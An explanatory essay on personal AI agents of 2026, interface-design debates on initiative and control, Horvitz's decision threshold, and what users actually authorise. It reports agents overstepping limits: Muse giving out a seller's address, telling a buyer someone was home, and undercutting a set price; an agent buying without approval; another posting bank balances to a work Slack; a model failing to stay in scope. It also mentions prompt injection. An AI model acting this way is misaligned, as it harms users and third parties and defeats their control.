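# AI interfaces that act for their users, and what becomes of human oversight

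## What these interfaces do that a chatbot does not

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by reading data and using tools. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, leaving the person to do any task that follows, such as sending a letter or booking a seat. The agent interface is the screen, voice or message channel through which a person instructs an agent and learns what it has done. It often looks like a chat window, so an agent is easy to mistake for a chatbot.

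The shift took about two years. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave developers a "computer use" feature that let Claude control the mouse and keyboard to browse, schedule appointments and fill in forms (NZ Herald, *Anthropic says latest AI model can control users' computers*). In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. These systems worked when somebody gave them a task. The personal agents that came out in the autumn of 2026 run on their own computers in the cloud, read their users' mail and calendars, and make suggestions the user did not ask for.

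Such an agent is multimodal, which means it takes input in several forms: typed text, speech, pictures, screenshots and notifications from other programs. Screenshots let it use websites that were never meant for software. The program around the model captures an image of the screen, the model locates the button or text field and returns a click or some keystrokes, and the program captures the next image. Meta built its agent on Muse Spark, the first model in its Muse family, which the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes as "natively multimodal" and able to use tools. Notifications also let an agent start work without a request. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can start investigating a software bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and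 act* (2026).

Besides using a browser, an agent can work through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox or calendar. A connector limits the agent to a list of operations, and a user or an administrator can allow some and withhold others. For example, Anthropic's connector to Microsoft 365 at first let Claude only search and read. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in July 2026 the company added write tools, which let Claude draft and send email, manage calendar events and change mailbox settings once an administrator has consented. Teams, Microsoft's chat service, stayed read-only. A browser session has no such list, so an agent that has logged in to a shop can press whatever the customer could press, unless some other control stops it.

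### The working loop

Meta's agent, Muse, supplies an example small enough to follow to the end. Before the launch a site called TestingCatalog published screenshots, and Digital Trends described one of them. Muse finds a permission slip for a school trip in the user's email and fills it in. It notices that the trip needs a chaperone, checks that the user (presumably a parent) is free, and asks whether to sign the parent up and send a confirmation email. The parent approves, and Muse promises a reminder to pack lunch. This is a picture from before the release and no record of a run on a real mailbox, so it tells us nothing about how often Muse gets such things right. It does show the mechanism well. Broken into steps, the work goes roughly like this:

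1. Something arrives. It can be a request, typed or spoken, or an event. Here it is an email from the school; Digital Trends mentions no request from the parent.
2. The model forms a goal and a plan. A message with a blank form in it suggests the goal of returning the form completed.
3. It reads the data that the plan calls for, such as the text of the slip and whatever it already holds about the family.
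4. It calls a tool. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names an operation and its particulars, for instance a calendar lookup for the day of the trip. The model never touches the calendar. Ordinary software reads the text and runs the lookup.
5. It observes the result, which the software adds to the model's input.
6. It goes round again. The slip mentions a chaperone, which gives the model a second goal, which sends it to the calendar, which shows a free day.
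7. It presents an outcome. In this case the outcome is a question, and the parent's answer starts another round, with the sign-up and the confirmation email as its tool calls.

The sixth step distinguishes an agent from a script. A script for returning permission slips would only have returned the slip, but Muse read something along the way that gave it another thing to do. That is useful, since a parent might well have missed the line about chaperones, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything that a short instruction will lead to.

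The gap between the fourth and fifth steps matters for control because a tool call is only a proposal until other software carries it out, which leaves room for a check. Meta uses a separate system called Sentinel to allow an action, block it or pass it to the user.

How often the loop starts depends partly on money. Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, checks the connected accounts every few hours. The company's stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, is that nonstop checking would use up a subscriber's plan much faster. An email that reaches the parent at nine may not reach the agent until noon.

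### Four functions

The loop has four functions that an agent may perform: setting objectives (deciding that a chaperone is worth offering), gathering data (reading the mailbox and the calendar), presenting data (choosing what to show the parent, and when) and acting (filling in the form, sending the email). A product can leave one of these almost entirely to the user and another almost entirely to the software.

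| Function | Chatbot | Browser agent, 2025 | Personal agent, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | The user, one message at a time | The user gives a task; the agent plans the steps | The user names long-running goals; the agent also proposes tasks |
| Gathering data | What the user types or uploads, perhaps a web search | Websites and connected files, for the task in hand | Connected accounts, read in the background, plus memory of earlier exchanges |
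| Presenting data | An answer to the question | A report or slide deck when the task ends, questions on the way | Briefings and messages at moments the agent picks |
| Acting | Nothing outside the conversation | Clicks, forms and purchases, with the user close by for sensitive steps | Work with the app closed; a question before sensitive actions |

The middle column is based mostly on ChatGPT agent, and two of its safeguards show how much the products have changed since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts, whenever the user became inactive or navigated away from the conversation. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, because hidden instructions on a web page might trick the agent into leaking what it remembered. OpenAI said it might revisit both measures. Fourteen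 months later, it promoted Dots for doing the opposite. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a Dot never stops working and carries its memory from one channel to another. Users are now normally absent while the agent works.

OpenAI also limits what a Dot can do when it has no assigned task. It does what the company calls proactive research through the connected apps, but it can only read. According to The Indian Express, it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser on its own. In terms of the four functions, the idle Dot has wide freedom to gather data, some freedom to decide what is worth looking into, and none to act.

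Most of the limits that makers advertise apply when an agent acts. They promise that it will ask before sending an email or making a purchase, and these are sensible places to stop. But an agent can also fail its user without acting. Anthropic promises that Duet will send a message only when something needs attention, but concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency, according to The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, which carries a Reuters report. Suppose an agent mistook a school's email for a newsletter and left it out of a parent's morning briefing. The agent would ask the parent nothing, since there would be no action to approve, and the permission slip would go unsigned. The parent could still check the mailbox herself, but the product is meant to spare her from having to.

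Who should take the initiative in each function is an old dispute among interface designers, older than any of these products.

### The products in late 2026

Muse came out in the United States in September 2026. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that they can give it anything from a single email to a long-term goal, for which it draws up a plan and then "advances the work on its own". It runs on a virtual machine, an isolated software-based computer on Meta's servers, with its own browser. It keeps working after the user closes the app and sends a message when something changes or when it needs approval. For a service like email, users decide whether Muse may only read messages or also send them, and Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports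 that users can see the agent's browser, and that Muse has a free tier and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

Muse has connectors to Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health, among others. It can also write its own connection to any service with a public API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), so it is not limited to the connectors listed on the settings page. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* that users have to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". That is a fair account of how such a product becomes useful, but Shah is also asking people to widen the agent's permissions over time.

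OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, has its own cloud computer and connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post. Users set rules for which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. They can write to it in ChatGPT or talk to it by voice call. OpenAI also lists text messages, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that texting was not yet available at launch and that a Dot cannot start a call. Each user gets one Dot for now, though OpenAI expects teams of them later. It is also previewing specialist Dots for companies, which have their own identity and credentials and handle jobs such as procurement and invoice processing.

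Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October 2026, for professionals and small businesses. Each morning Duet reads the user's email and calendar, ranks the tasks and can draft replies for review. It puts finished work, such as slide decks and financial models, in a "Make" tab, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). It has more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, and uses its own browser where no connector exists. Duet differs from Muse in how users can oversee this browsing. In the preview they can neither watch Duet work in the browser nor take the browser over, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent can manage your work*. Anthropic does not let Duet trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, while a classifier called auto mode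 decides whether to allow many other actions.

Dots has several competitors. SpaceXAI unveiled Grok Bot a few weeks before Dots, Google offers Gemini Spark, Apple has rebuilt Siri, and a startup called Instinct has raised a billion dollars. The makers' statements and reporters' accounts of launch events describe what these agents are supposed to do.

### Interfaces that the model draws

In ordinary software, a designer decides once which buttons, fields and charts a screen has, and every user gets the same ones. Chat assistants have begun to create these elements during a conversation. The model writes code or a structured description of a panel, and the app turns it into elements the user can view or press. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude gained charts and diagrams inside its replies in March 2026, and later that month its phone app could open fully interactive apps within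 a conversation. Since June, drafts have opened beside the chat, where the user can mark a passage and type the change they want. OpenAI appears to be heading the same way. A news teaser that ran beside MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) announces ChatGPT responses with tappable buttons, forms and charts, but gives little detail.

In the school-trip case, the agent might draw the day of the trip as a timeline, with the parent's other appointments on it and two buttons below. The parent can take that in at a glance, so it could be a real improvement over a paragraph of text.

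The system that needs the user's answer now also designs the form for giving it. Suppose the school requires chaperones to attend a briefing the evening before, and the model leaves this out of the panel it shows a parent. On a fixed form, an empty box marked "other obligations" would show the parent that something was missing. A panel generated for this one occasion has no such box, and the parent has never seen another version to compare it with. Generated interfaces therefore give the system more control over what users see than their modest appearance suggests, and a rule that only limits what an agent may do does not cover that control.

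### How reliable computer use is

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models carry out tasks by operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra, the model inside Dots, scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes a task, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The time per task fell by nearly half, a larger improvement than the gain in score. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the times are based on simulated delays.

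A percentage like this is easy to misread because long tasks can be scored in two ways. Full-completion scoring counts a task only if everything in it is right at the end, while partial scoring gives credit for each part that is right. If Muse filled in the slip and checked the calendar but failed to send the confirmation, it might score two thirds under partial scoring but would score zero under full-completion scoring. The school would also consider the task not done.

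Astra scored 72.6 percent. Whichever scoring method was used, a completed task earns a full point and an unfinished one earns part of a point or nothing. If every task carries equal weight, Astra therefore completed at most 72.6 percent of them, and more than one in four ended with something undone or wrong. If the score includes partial credit, the share of completed tasks may be a good deal lower.

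Long tasks are hard partly because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot repair mistakes, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98 percent per step, it completes twenty steps about 67 percent of the time. Real agents do better than this because they observe each result and can try again. Trying again can fix a mistyped date in a form that is still open, but not an email that has already gone to the school.

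Benchmark tasks are also tidier than household errands. The evidence from outside the laboratory is anecdotal so far, but it also suggests that agents make mistakes. The Indian Express reports that Dots stumbled a few times in OpenAI's own demonstrations on stage. Anthropic concedes that Duet is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets. Meta wrote of its agent, in a post quoted by Engadget, that "Muse can and will still make mistakes", though it expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. Some errands will fail however good the model is, because some businesses do not want agents as customers. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

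## When software should act, ask or leave the user in control

Because agents make mistakes, it matters which steps they may start by themselves. Interface designers say that whoever starts the next piece of work has the initiative, and the other side responds. In an ordinary desktop program, nothing happens until the user clicks, so she always has the initiative. An agent can have it too, and then much depends on where its goal came from.

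*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), the edited transcript of a debate between the interface researchers Shneiderman and Maes, mentions three early programs that differed in how their goals were set. In Kasbah, a marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the user stated the goal, such as selling a CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. The Remembrance Agent inferred goals. When somebody opened an email, it brought up earlier messages from the same sender, in case she had forgotten to answer one. Yenta proposed goals unasked. It drew keywords from its users' email and files and introduced people who shared a rare interest, so two strangers at a conference might end up scuba diving together.

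In the school-trip example, Muse inferred that the parent wanted the permission slip returned, and it proposed that she serve as a chaperone. Muse could be wrong about the slip, because she either wants it returned or she doesn't. But she may have had no view about chaperoning until the message arrived, and her answer may depend on its wording. How often users say yes is therefore a reasonable check on an agent's inferences but a poor one on its proposals, because an agent could get more users to agree just by being persuasive.

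### The 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent interfaces and in March at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They argued mostly about the future. Even CHI 97's press release for the March debate, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), acknowledges that successful agents were very rare.

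Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* gives it three principles. The screen continuously shows the objects and actions of interest. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands. Each step is quick, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect at once.

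His main example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as coloured points, with year on one axis and popularity on the other. The user narrowed the selection with sliders, the display changed within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. She could see what was there, knew what a slider would do, and could move it back if she had removed too many films.

Shneiderman doubted that software could easily work out people's intentions. He cited EAGER, a program that watched for repeated actions and, when it recognised two similar sequences, showed a small smiling cat on the screen to offer help with the rest. It did well on two tasks in a test with seven people, but the approach was hard to generalise. He also thought that occasional wrong guesses did more damage than their frequency suggests, because after one surprise a user has to stop to see what happened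 and can't be sure what the software will do next time. Asking first would help, he wrote, but the question might itself break the user's concentration and annoy her.

Another of his arguments came from a display of 4,700 juvenile-justice cases. Odd lines of points that looked like a bug in the program turned out to represent young people whom the authorities had brought in on the same day, in the same county, on the same narcotics charge. Nobody had expected that pattern, so nobody could have told an agent to look for it. The argument is somewhat weaker now, since current models could probably spot such a cluster, but a user who reads only an agent's summary still depends on the agent to mention it.

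Maes wanted software that knows its user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things and adapts as the user's interests change. Maes argued that the existing style of interface came from a time when one trained person used one computer and had put every file on it. By 1997 the screen gave access to a network that changed every day, many users couldn't program a video recorder, and they had more and more to keep track of. When people have too much to keep track of, Maes argued, they have to delegate, as professors do with students.

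Her best argument was that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, because she wanted somebody else to do it. Even if Shneiderman was right about everything he claimed for good interfaces, people would still have a reason to delegate. She didn't mind the mechanic choosing the method, as long as the car ran and she saved time.

Shneiderman said he had searched the website of Firefly, Maes's own entertainment recommender, for agents and found only a pleasant interface with things to click. He conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms might be useful out of sight, as they are in a car engine, provided the pedal always does the same thing. Maes answered that Firefly did contain an agent, which watched users' preferences and made recommendations without needing a cartoon face. She added that Shneiderman's examples suited professional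 users and tidy databases, while her own users were untrained and used the Web, which nobody had organised.

By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. Both wanted users to understand what the software was doing and to stay in control of it. Both thought that an agent needs a good conventional interface around it, and Maes imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the films its user might like. She had been more combative in her written statement in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, where she predicted that direct manipulation would have to "give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two complementary. That view has held up better, since people still set an agent's permissions by pressing labelled buttons.

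Maes and Shneiderman did not settle what to do when errors can cause serious harm. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had kept to applications where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Agents that write to clients and spend money fall outside that limit, so her case for delegation would need further argument to cover them. Shneiderman said that people in an emergency switch off automation they can't predict, even when it might have helped. He also called for experiments with real users and real tasks, but neither speaker presented a trial comparing an agent with a direct-manipulation interface on the same task.

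### A threshold for acting

Two years later Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two positions. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes software in which either the user or the system may make the next move. For example, AIDE, a statistics assistant that appears in the essay collection *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, suggested analyses and also took directions about what to do next. Horvitz contributed a rule for deciding when the system should act. Mutlu still teaches the paper to interaction-design students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

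Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. The designers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

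There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Only two differences between these numbers affect the choice:

- *b* is what she gains if the system acts when she wants the action, compared with its doing nothing.
- *c* is what she loses if it acts when she doesn't want the action, again compared with its doing nothing.

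Let *p* be the probability that she wants it. Doing nothing counts as zero, and acting is worth

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is positive when *p* × *b* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *c*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*b* + *c*) > *c*, so the system should act only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose an agent could archive a newsletter for its user. A tidier inbox is worth 1, and having to retrieve a newsletter she wanted to read is worth −1. The threshold for acting is 1/2, so the agent should archive the newsletter whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Now suppose the agent could send a letter to a client. Sending a letter the user wanted sent is again worth 1, but sending an unwanted one is worth −19, because it might promise a discount she never meant to give. The threshold rises to 19/20, or 95 percent. An agent that is 90 percent sure in both cases should archive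 the newsletter but not send the letter.

LookOut could also ask. Let a question cost *k* in time and interruption, and assume for now that the user always answers correctly. The agent then acts only when she wants it to, so she gets *b* with probability *p* and never suffers *c*. Asking is worth *p* × *b* − *k*. For the client letter, with *p* at 0.9 and *k* at 0.1:

- Acting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1.0.
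- Asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.

So the agent should ask. If the user approved everything without reading it, asking would be worth −1.1, slightly worse than sending the letter without asking.

When the software can ask the user, asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above *k*/*b*, and acting is better than asking if *p* is above 1 − *k*/*c*.

| | Archiving a newsletter | Writing to a client |
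|---|---|---|
| Gain *b* and loss *c* | 1 and 1 | 1 and 19 |
| Act, if asking is impossible | *p* above 0.5 | *p* above 0.95 |
| Do nothing, if a question costs 0.1 | *p* below 0.1 | *p* below 0.1 |
| Ask | *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 | *p* from 0.1 to about 0.995 |
| Act without asking | *p* above 0.9 | *p* above about 0.995 |

The newsletter column may look wrong, because few people want an agent that asks about newsletters whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. But the column uses a value of *k*, the burden of asking, that suits a single prompt. One prompt may outweigh only a tenth of the value of a tidy inbox, but the thirtieth prompt of the morning is more of a burden. Once *k* exceeds *bc*/(*b* + *c*), asking is never the best choice, whatever the probability. That limit is 0.5 for the newsletter and 0.95 for the letter, so an agent should stop asking about newsletters long before it stops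 asking about letters.

Much of Horvitz's paper is about reducing these harms. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting rises. When the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut therefore adjusted the timing of its offers. Horvitz's group measured how long people stayed on a message before they wanted the calendar, found that this time increased with the message's length, and delayed the offer to match. LookOut also did less when it had less information. If it couldn't find a date in an email, it opened the calendar to the likely week and left the rest to the user. For the client letter, the equivalent is to write a draft without sending it, which gives the user part of the benefit with little of the risk.

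Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds. The approval rules that users set for Dots seem to descend from this scheme, but they sort by kind of action, while Horvitz's rule also depends on how sure the system is in each case. A rule that lets the agent archive mail without asking may let it archive a message even when it is only 40 percent sure the user wants that. But fixed categories are easier to understand and predict, which Shneiderman would have seen as an advantage.

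### Getting the probability right

The rule requires *p* to be calibrated, so that users want the action in about nine out of ten of the cases given 0.9. Errors in *p* do more harm when *c* is large. Suppose an agent estimates *p* for the client letter at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.90. The agent calculates that sending is worth 0.97 − 0.57 = 0.40, but the user actually faces an expected loss of 1.0.

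LookOut could make such an error because half of its training messages were relevant to a calendar. In a mailbox where only one message in ten is relevant, an estimate of 0.9 from that classifier corresponds to a real probability of only 0.5, unless something corrects for the difference. LookOut kept learning from its user's mail, which should have helped. Horvitz reports timing data from several users but no trial comparing how well people scheduled with and without LookOut, so the experiments Shneiderman had asked for were still missing.

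LookOut also had an easier job than a present-day agent, because it handled only one family of goals and its user soon showed whether she wanted the calendar. An agent that might do any of a thousand things has to estimate *p* for goals it has rarely or never encountered. When it proposes a goal unasked, it isn't clear what *p* is the probability of. I think it makes most sense to treat the suggestion itself as the action, with a small gain if it proves useful and a small loss if it only interrupts. Muse can then suggest chaperoning on fairly weak evidence, but signing the parent up is a separate action with its own threshold.

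### Irreversible acts, unknown losses and other people

**Irreversible acts.** An undo button lowers *c* only if the user notices the mistake. Suppose an agent archives a client's message because it looks like a newsletter. The loss is 0.2 if the user notices and retrieves the message, and 10 if she misses it. If she notices nine times in ten, the average loss is 1.18 and the threshold is about 0.54. If she notices half the time, the average loss is 5.1 and the threshold is about 0.84. For a user who never opens the archive, archiving might as well be permanent, even though the software can reverse it.

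The rule also has trouble with acts that nobody can undo, because it gives doing nothing a value of zero, as if the agent could never act later. Usually the agent can. It could hold the client letter until the user is back at her desk and send it then, but it can't take the letter back once it's sent. If a two-hour delay subtracts 0.1, waiting for her is worth 0.8, the same as asking. An agent that compares only "send now" with "never send" will therefore send too often.

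**Unknown losses.** Nobody knows that the loss from an unwanted letter is 19. The rule needs the average loss, and rare disasters can make up most of an average. Suppose that 99 out of 100 unwanted letters each cause a loss of 1, and the other loses the client, a loss of 1,900. The average is about 20. An agent that estimated the loss from its first fifty mistakes would have a 60 percent chance of never having lost a client. In that case it would set *c* to 1 and the threshold to 0.5, and it would keep sending letters that were only slightly more likely than not to be wanted.

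The rule may be easier to use as a limit on the loss. At a given *p*, acting is worthwhile only if *c* is less than *b* × *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 90 percent, that limit is nine times the gain. A user who can't put a number on the harm from an unwanted letter can probably say whether it might be more than nine times the benefit of a wanted one, and for most client letters it surely might. Asking also looks better than the threshold alone suggests, because its value doesn't depend on *c* if the user answers correctly. The agent can then do well without knowing how large the loss would be.

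**Losses that fall on third parties.** Horvitz's utilities are the user's. Suppose the client letter quotes figures from another client's file. The user may want it sent and may gain from it, while the other client is harmed. Let *t* be that harm, which occurs whenever the agent sends the letter, whether or not the user wanted it sent. If a loss to someone else counts as much as a loss to the user, the threshold becomes (*c* + *t*)/(*b* + *c*). A *t* of 0.5 raises it from 0.95 to 0.975. A *t* of 2 raises it to 1.05, and since no probability exceeds 1, the agent should not send the letter however sure it is that the user wants it sent.

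Asking her doesn't solve this, because however honestly she answers, the other client has had no say. A mild form of the problem arose with Yenta in the 1990s, because the email it read for keywords presumably included messages from people who had never signed up for it. The problem may also explain limits that seem excessive to users, such as Anthropic's refusal to let Duet move money between accounts even with approval. Asking for approval would be enough if users always answered correctly and only they could lose. A maker that doubts either assumption has reason to ban the action outright.

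### High automation with high control

Shneiderman came to reject the trade-off that Horvitz's rule appears to imply, in which leaving more decisions to the software leaves fewer to the user. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to scales that place human control at one end and automation at the other. He puts them on separate axes and argues that good design can often achieve a high level of both. He makes exceptions for cases such as airbags, which have to fire before anyone could approve it, and learning the piano, where the person wants to do the playing.

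*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents the two axes as a guide for designers. The National Academies' related statement, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), recommends letting people decide how much control they keep for each task.

Shneiderman's examples are mostly everyday machines. A lift passenger presses a button, sees it light up and watches the floor numbers change, while software coordinates several lifts and keeps the doors shut between floors. The most instructive example is a pump for pain medicine. The patient squeezes a trigger when she wants a dose, and the pump then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. In the more automated version he proposes, sensors and machine learning would also choose the size of the dose, and a hospital control centre would monitor hundreds of pumps. The patient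 still decides when she needs a dose, because sensors can't measure how much pain she feels, and the pump enforces a limit she might misjudge.

The most serious objection comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and it predates Shneiderman's paper. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes what she calls the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over when they must. On Shneiderman's diagram, moving a design to the right therefore tends to move it down as well, however many controls it has. A user may have a stop button, an audit trail and a full set of permissions and still not know when to press the button. Young and Stanton's *To automate or not to automate* discusses a drastic response, the "cliff-edge" principle of holding automation back until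 it can take over a task completely.

Shneiderman concedes part of this, listing the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant as open problems. He also says that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. This gap weakens his claim more than he acknowledges, because without a measure of control, a designer can place almost any product in the favourable corner by counting the controls it offers.

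Shneiderman's claim holds up best where the user's choice is simple and she sees the result soon enough to correct it. At the March 1997 debate, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers and the photographer didn't know where to aim it. In Shneiderman and Maes he tells this story as a warning about agents. In 2020 he used the phone camera, which automates far more, as a model of good design. The phone shows the picture before anyone presses the button, and a tap on the screen moves the focus. An agent that drafts a letter and leaves it open for editing gives the user much the same chance to check the result first. If the agent sends the letter while the app is closed, the user, like the photographer, can discover a mistake only afterwards.

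## What the user has actually authorised

An agent that works while its user is away has to rely on what she settled earlier, which usually means a few settings and a sentence or two of instructions. When something goes wrong, the argument is often about whether she had authorised it, and people use that word for four different things:

- The agent's **capability** is everything it could do if nothing stopped it, such as pressing any button in a browser.
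- Its **permissions** are what the surrounding software lets it read, do or disclose.
- The **instruction** is what the user told it, for example "sell my keyboard".
- Her **intention** is what she wanted, including conditions she never mentioned because a human helper would have taken them for granted. She wants the keyboard sold, and she doesn't want strangers at the door while she is out.

An agent's permissions are usually broader than the user's instruction. An agent that is allowed to send messages to sell a keyboard, for example, can send other messages too. If the user misunderstands what she has permitted, she has no reason to look for the mistake.

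Distinguishing the agent's permissions, the user's instructions and what the user understood she was agreeing to helps to locate a fault. If an agent reads a mailbox that its permissions exclude, the maker's security has failed. If it stays within its permissions but sells for less than the price the user named, the model has failed to follow an instruction. If it complies with both and she is still appalled, the product probably got her agreement to something she hadn't understood.

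A model may exceed even a clear permission. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Reading, acting and disclosing

Makers of AI agents usually separate permission to read from permission to write, meaning to change or send something. Disclosure should be a separate category because it combines the two. An agent that may read a bank account and post in a chat channel can post the balance there, even if the user considered each connection separately. A user who connects five sources to read from and three places to write to makes eight choices but opens fifteen routes for information.

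The label "read-only" means that the agent can't change anything in the account it reads. A user who sees that label can easily miss that the agent's other permissions determine what it can later do with the figures.

### An address and an "always allow" button

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes one sale from the buyer's side. A man named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. He agreed on a price and received an address. Some hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. He left after 20 minutes, and an hour later he got an apology in Robb's name.

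Robb had written none of this. He found out late that night, when Muse sent him the message "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup", according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

Robb first said he had never given Muse permission to share his address, but he corrected himself after going through the records with Meta's staff. Muse had drafted a reply template that included the pickup address he had entered. When prompted to let it send messages once or always, he had chosen always. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* quotes him as saying that the message then went to "everyone that gave me an offer". He told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), that he had assumed Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

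So Robb granted permission to send messages and believed he had kept the decisions for himself. But on Marketplace a message can answer a question, give away an address or close a deal, and a single button authorised all three. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. That may be correct about the setting, but it is a weak defence of the product, because a technology reviewer read the button and misunderstood it. Meta seems to accept some of this, since Robb says the company promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

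"Allow once" would have protected him, but he would have had to approve every reply, which is most of the work he wanted to avoid. A better design would let the agent answer questions on its own but stop before it accepts a price or gives out an address. Robb also suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The label would not have kept his address private, but Usman would have known that the assurance that somebody was home came from software.

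A second error in the same experiment differed in that Muse went against an explicit instruction. Robb had set a minimum price for a different item, but Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the mistake to the Associated Press without further comment.

That error also casts doubt on Robb's first remedy, which was to write to Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me". Muse apologised and agreed, but the message was just another instruction, and Muse had just missed one about price. Changing a setting would have been more reliable, provided that software outside the model enforced it. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

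### Store credit

Annica Benning uses an agent from the startup Instinct to shop online, order cars and book flights. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, she returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase and couldn't cancel the order.

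Benning had allowed the agent to shop, but she believed it would buy nothing without her approval. Her explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. The story includes no reply from Instinct, so the explanation is hers alone, but it is plausible. Programmers often attach a check to the event they have in mind, and if they are worried about an agent spending money, they would naturally think of a card payment. The agent had been told only to present alternatives, so she needed the check to stop it when it went beyond that instruction.

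Requiring approval for the order itself, however it was paid for, would have stopped the purchase, but even that rule may be too narrow. The same agent booked Benning a dinner in New York on an evening when it knew she had other plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for not turning up, though it agreed to waive the fee after she had the agent ask. A check on payments could easily miss such a booking, because no money is taken when it is made, yet the customer becomes liable for the fee. The check should therefore cover any commitment to pay, now or later.

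### Bank balances in the work Slack

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, ran two Grok Bot agents. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and he linked "Chief of Staff" to his work Slack. Personal CFO posted his checking and savings balances in a team message, along with the costs of a house project and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. Mac thought he had kept his private finances separate from his company until an employee sent him a warning with a screenshot.

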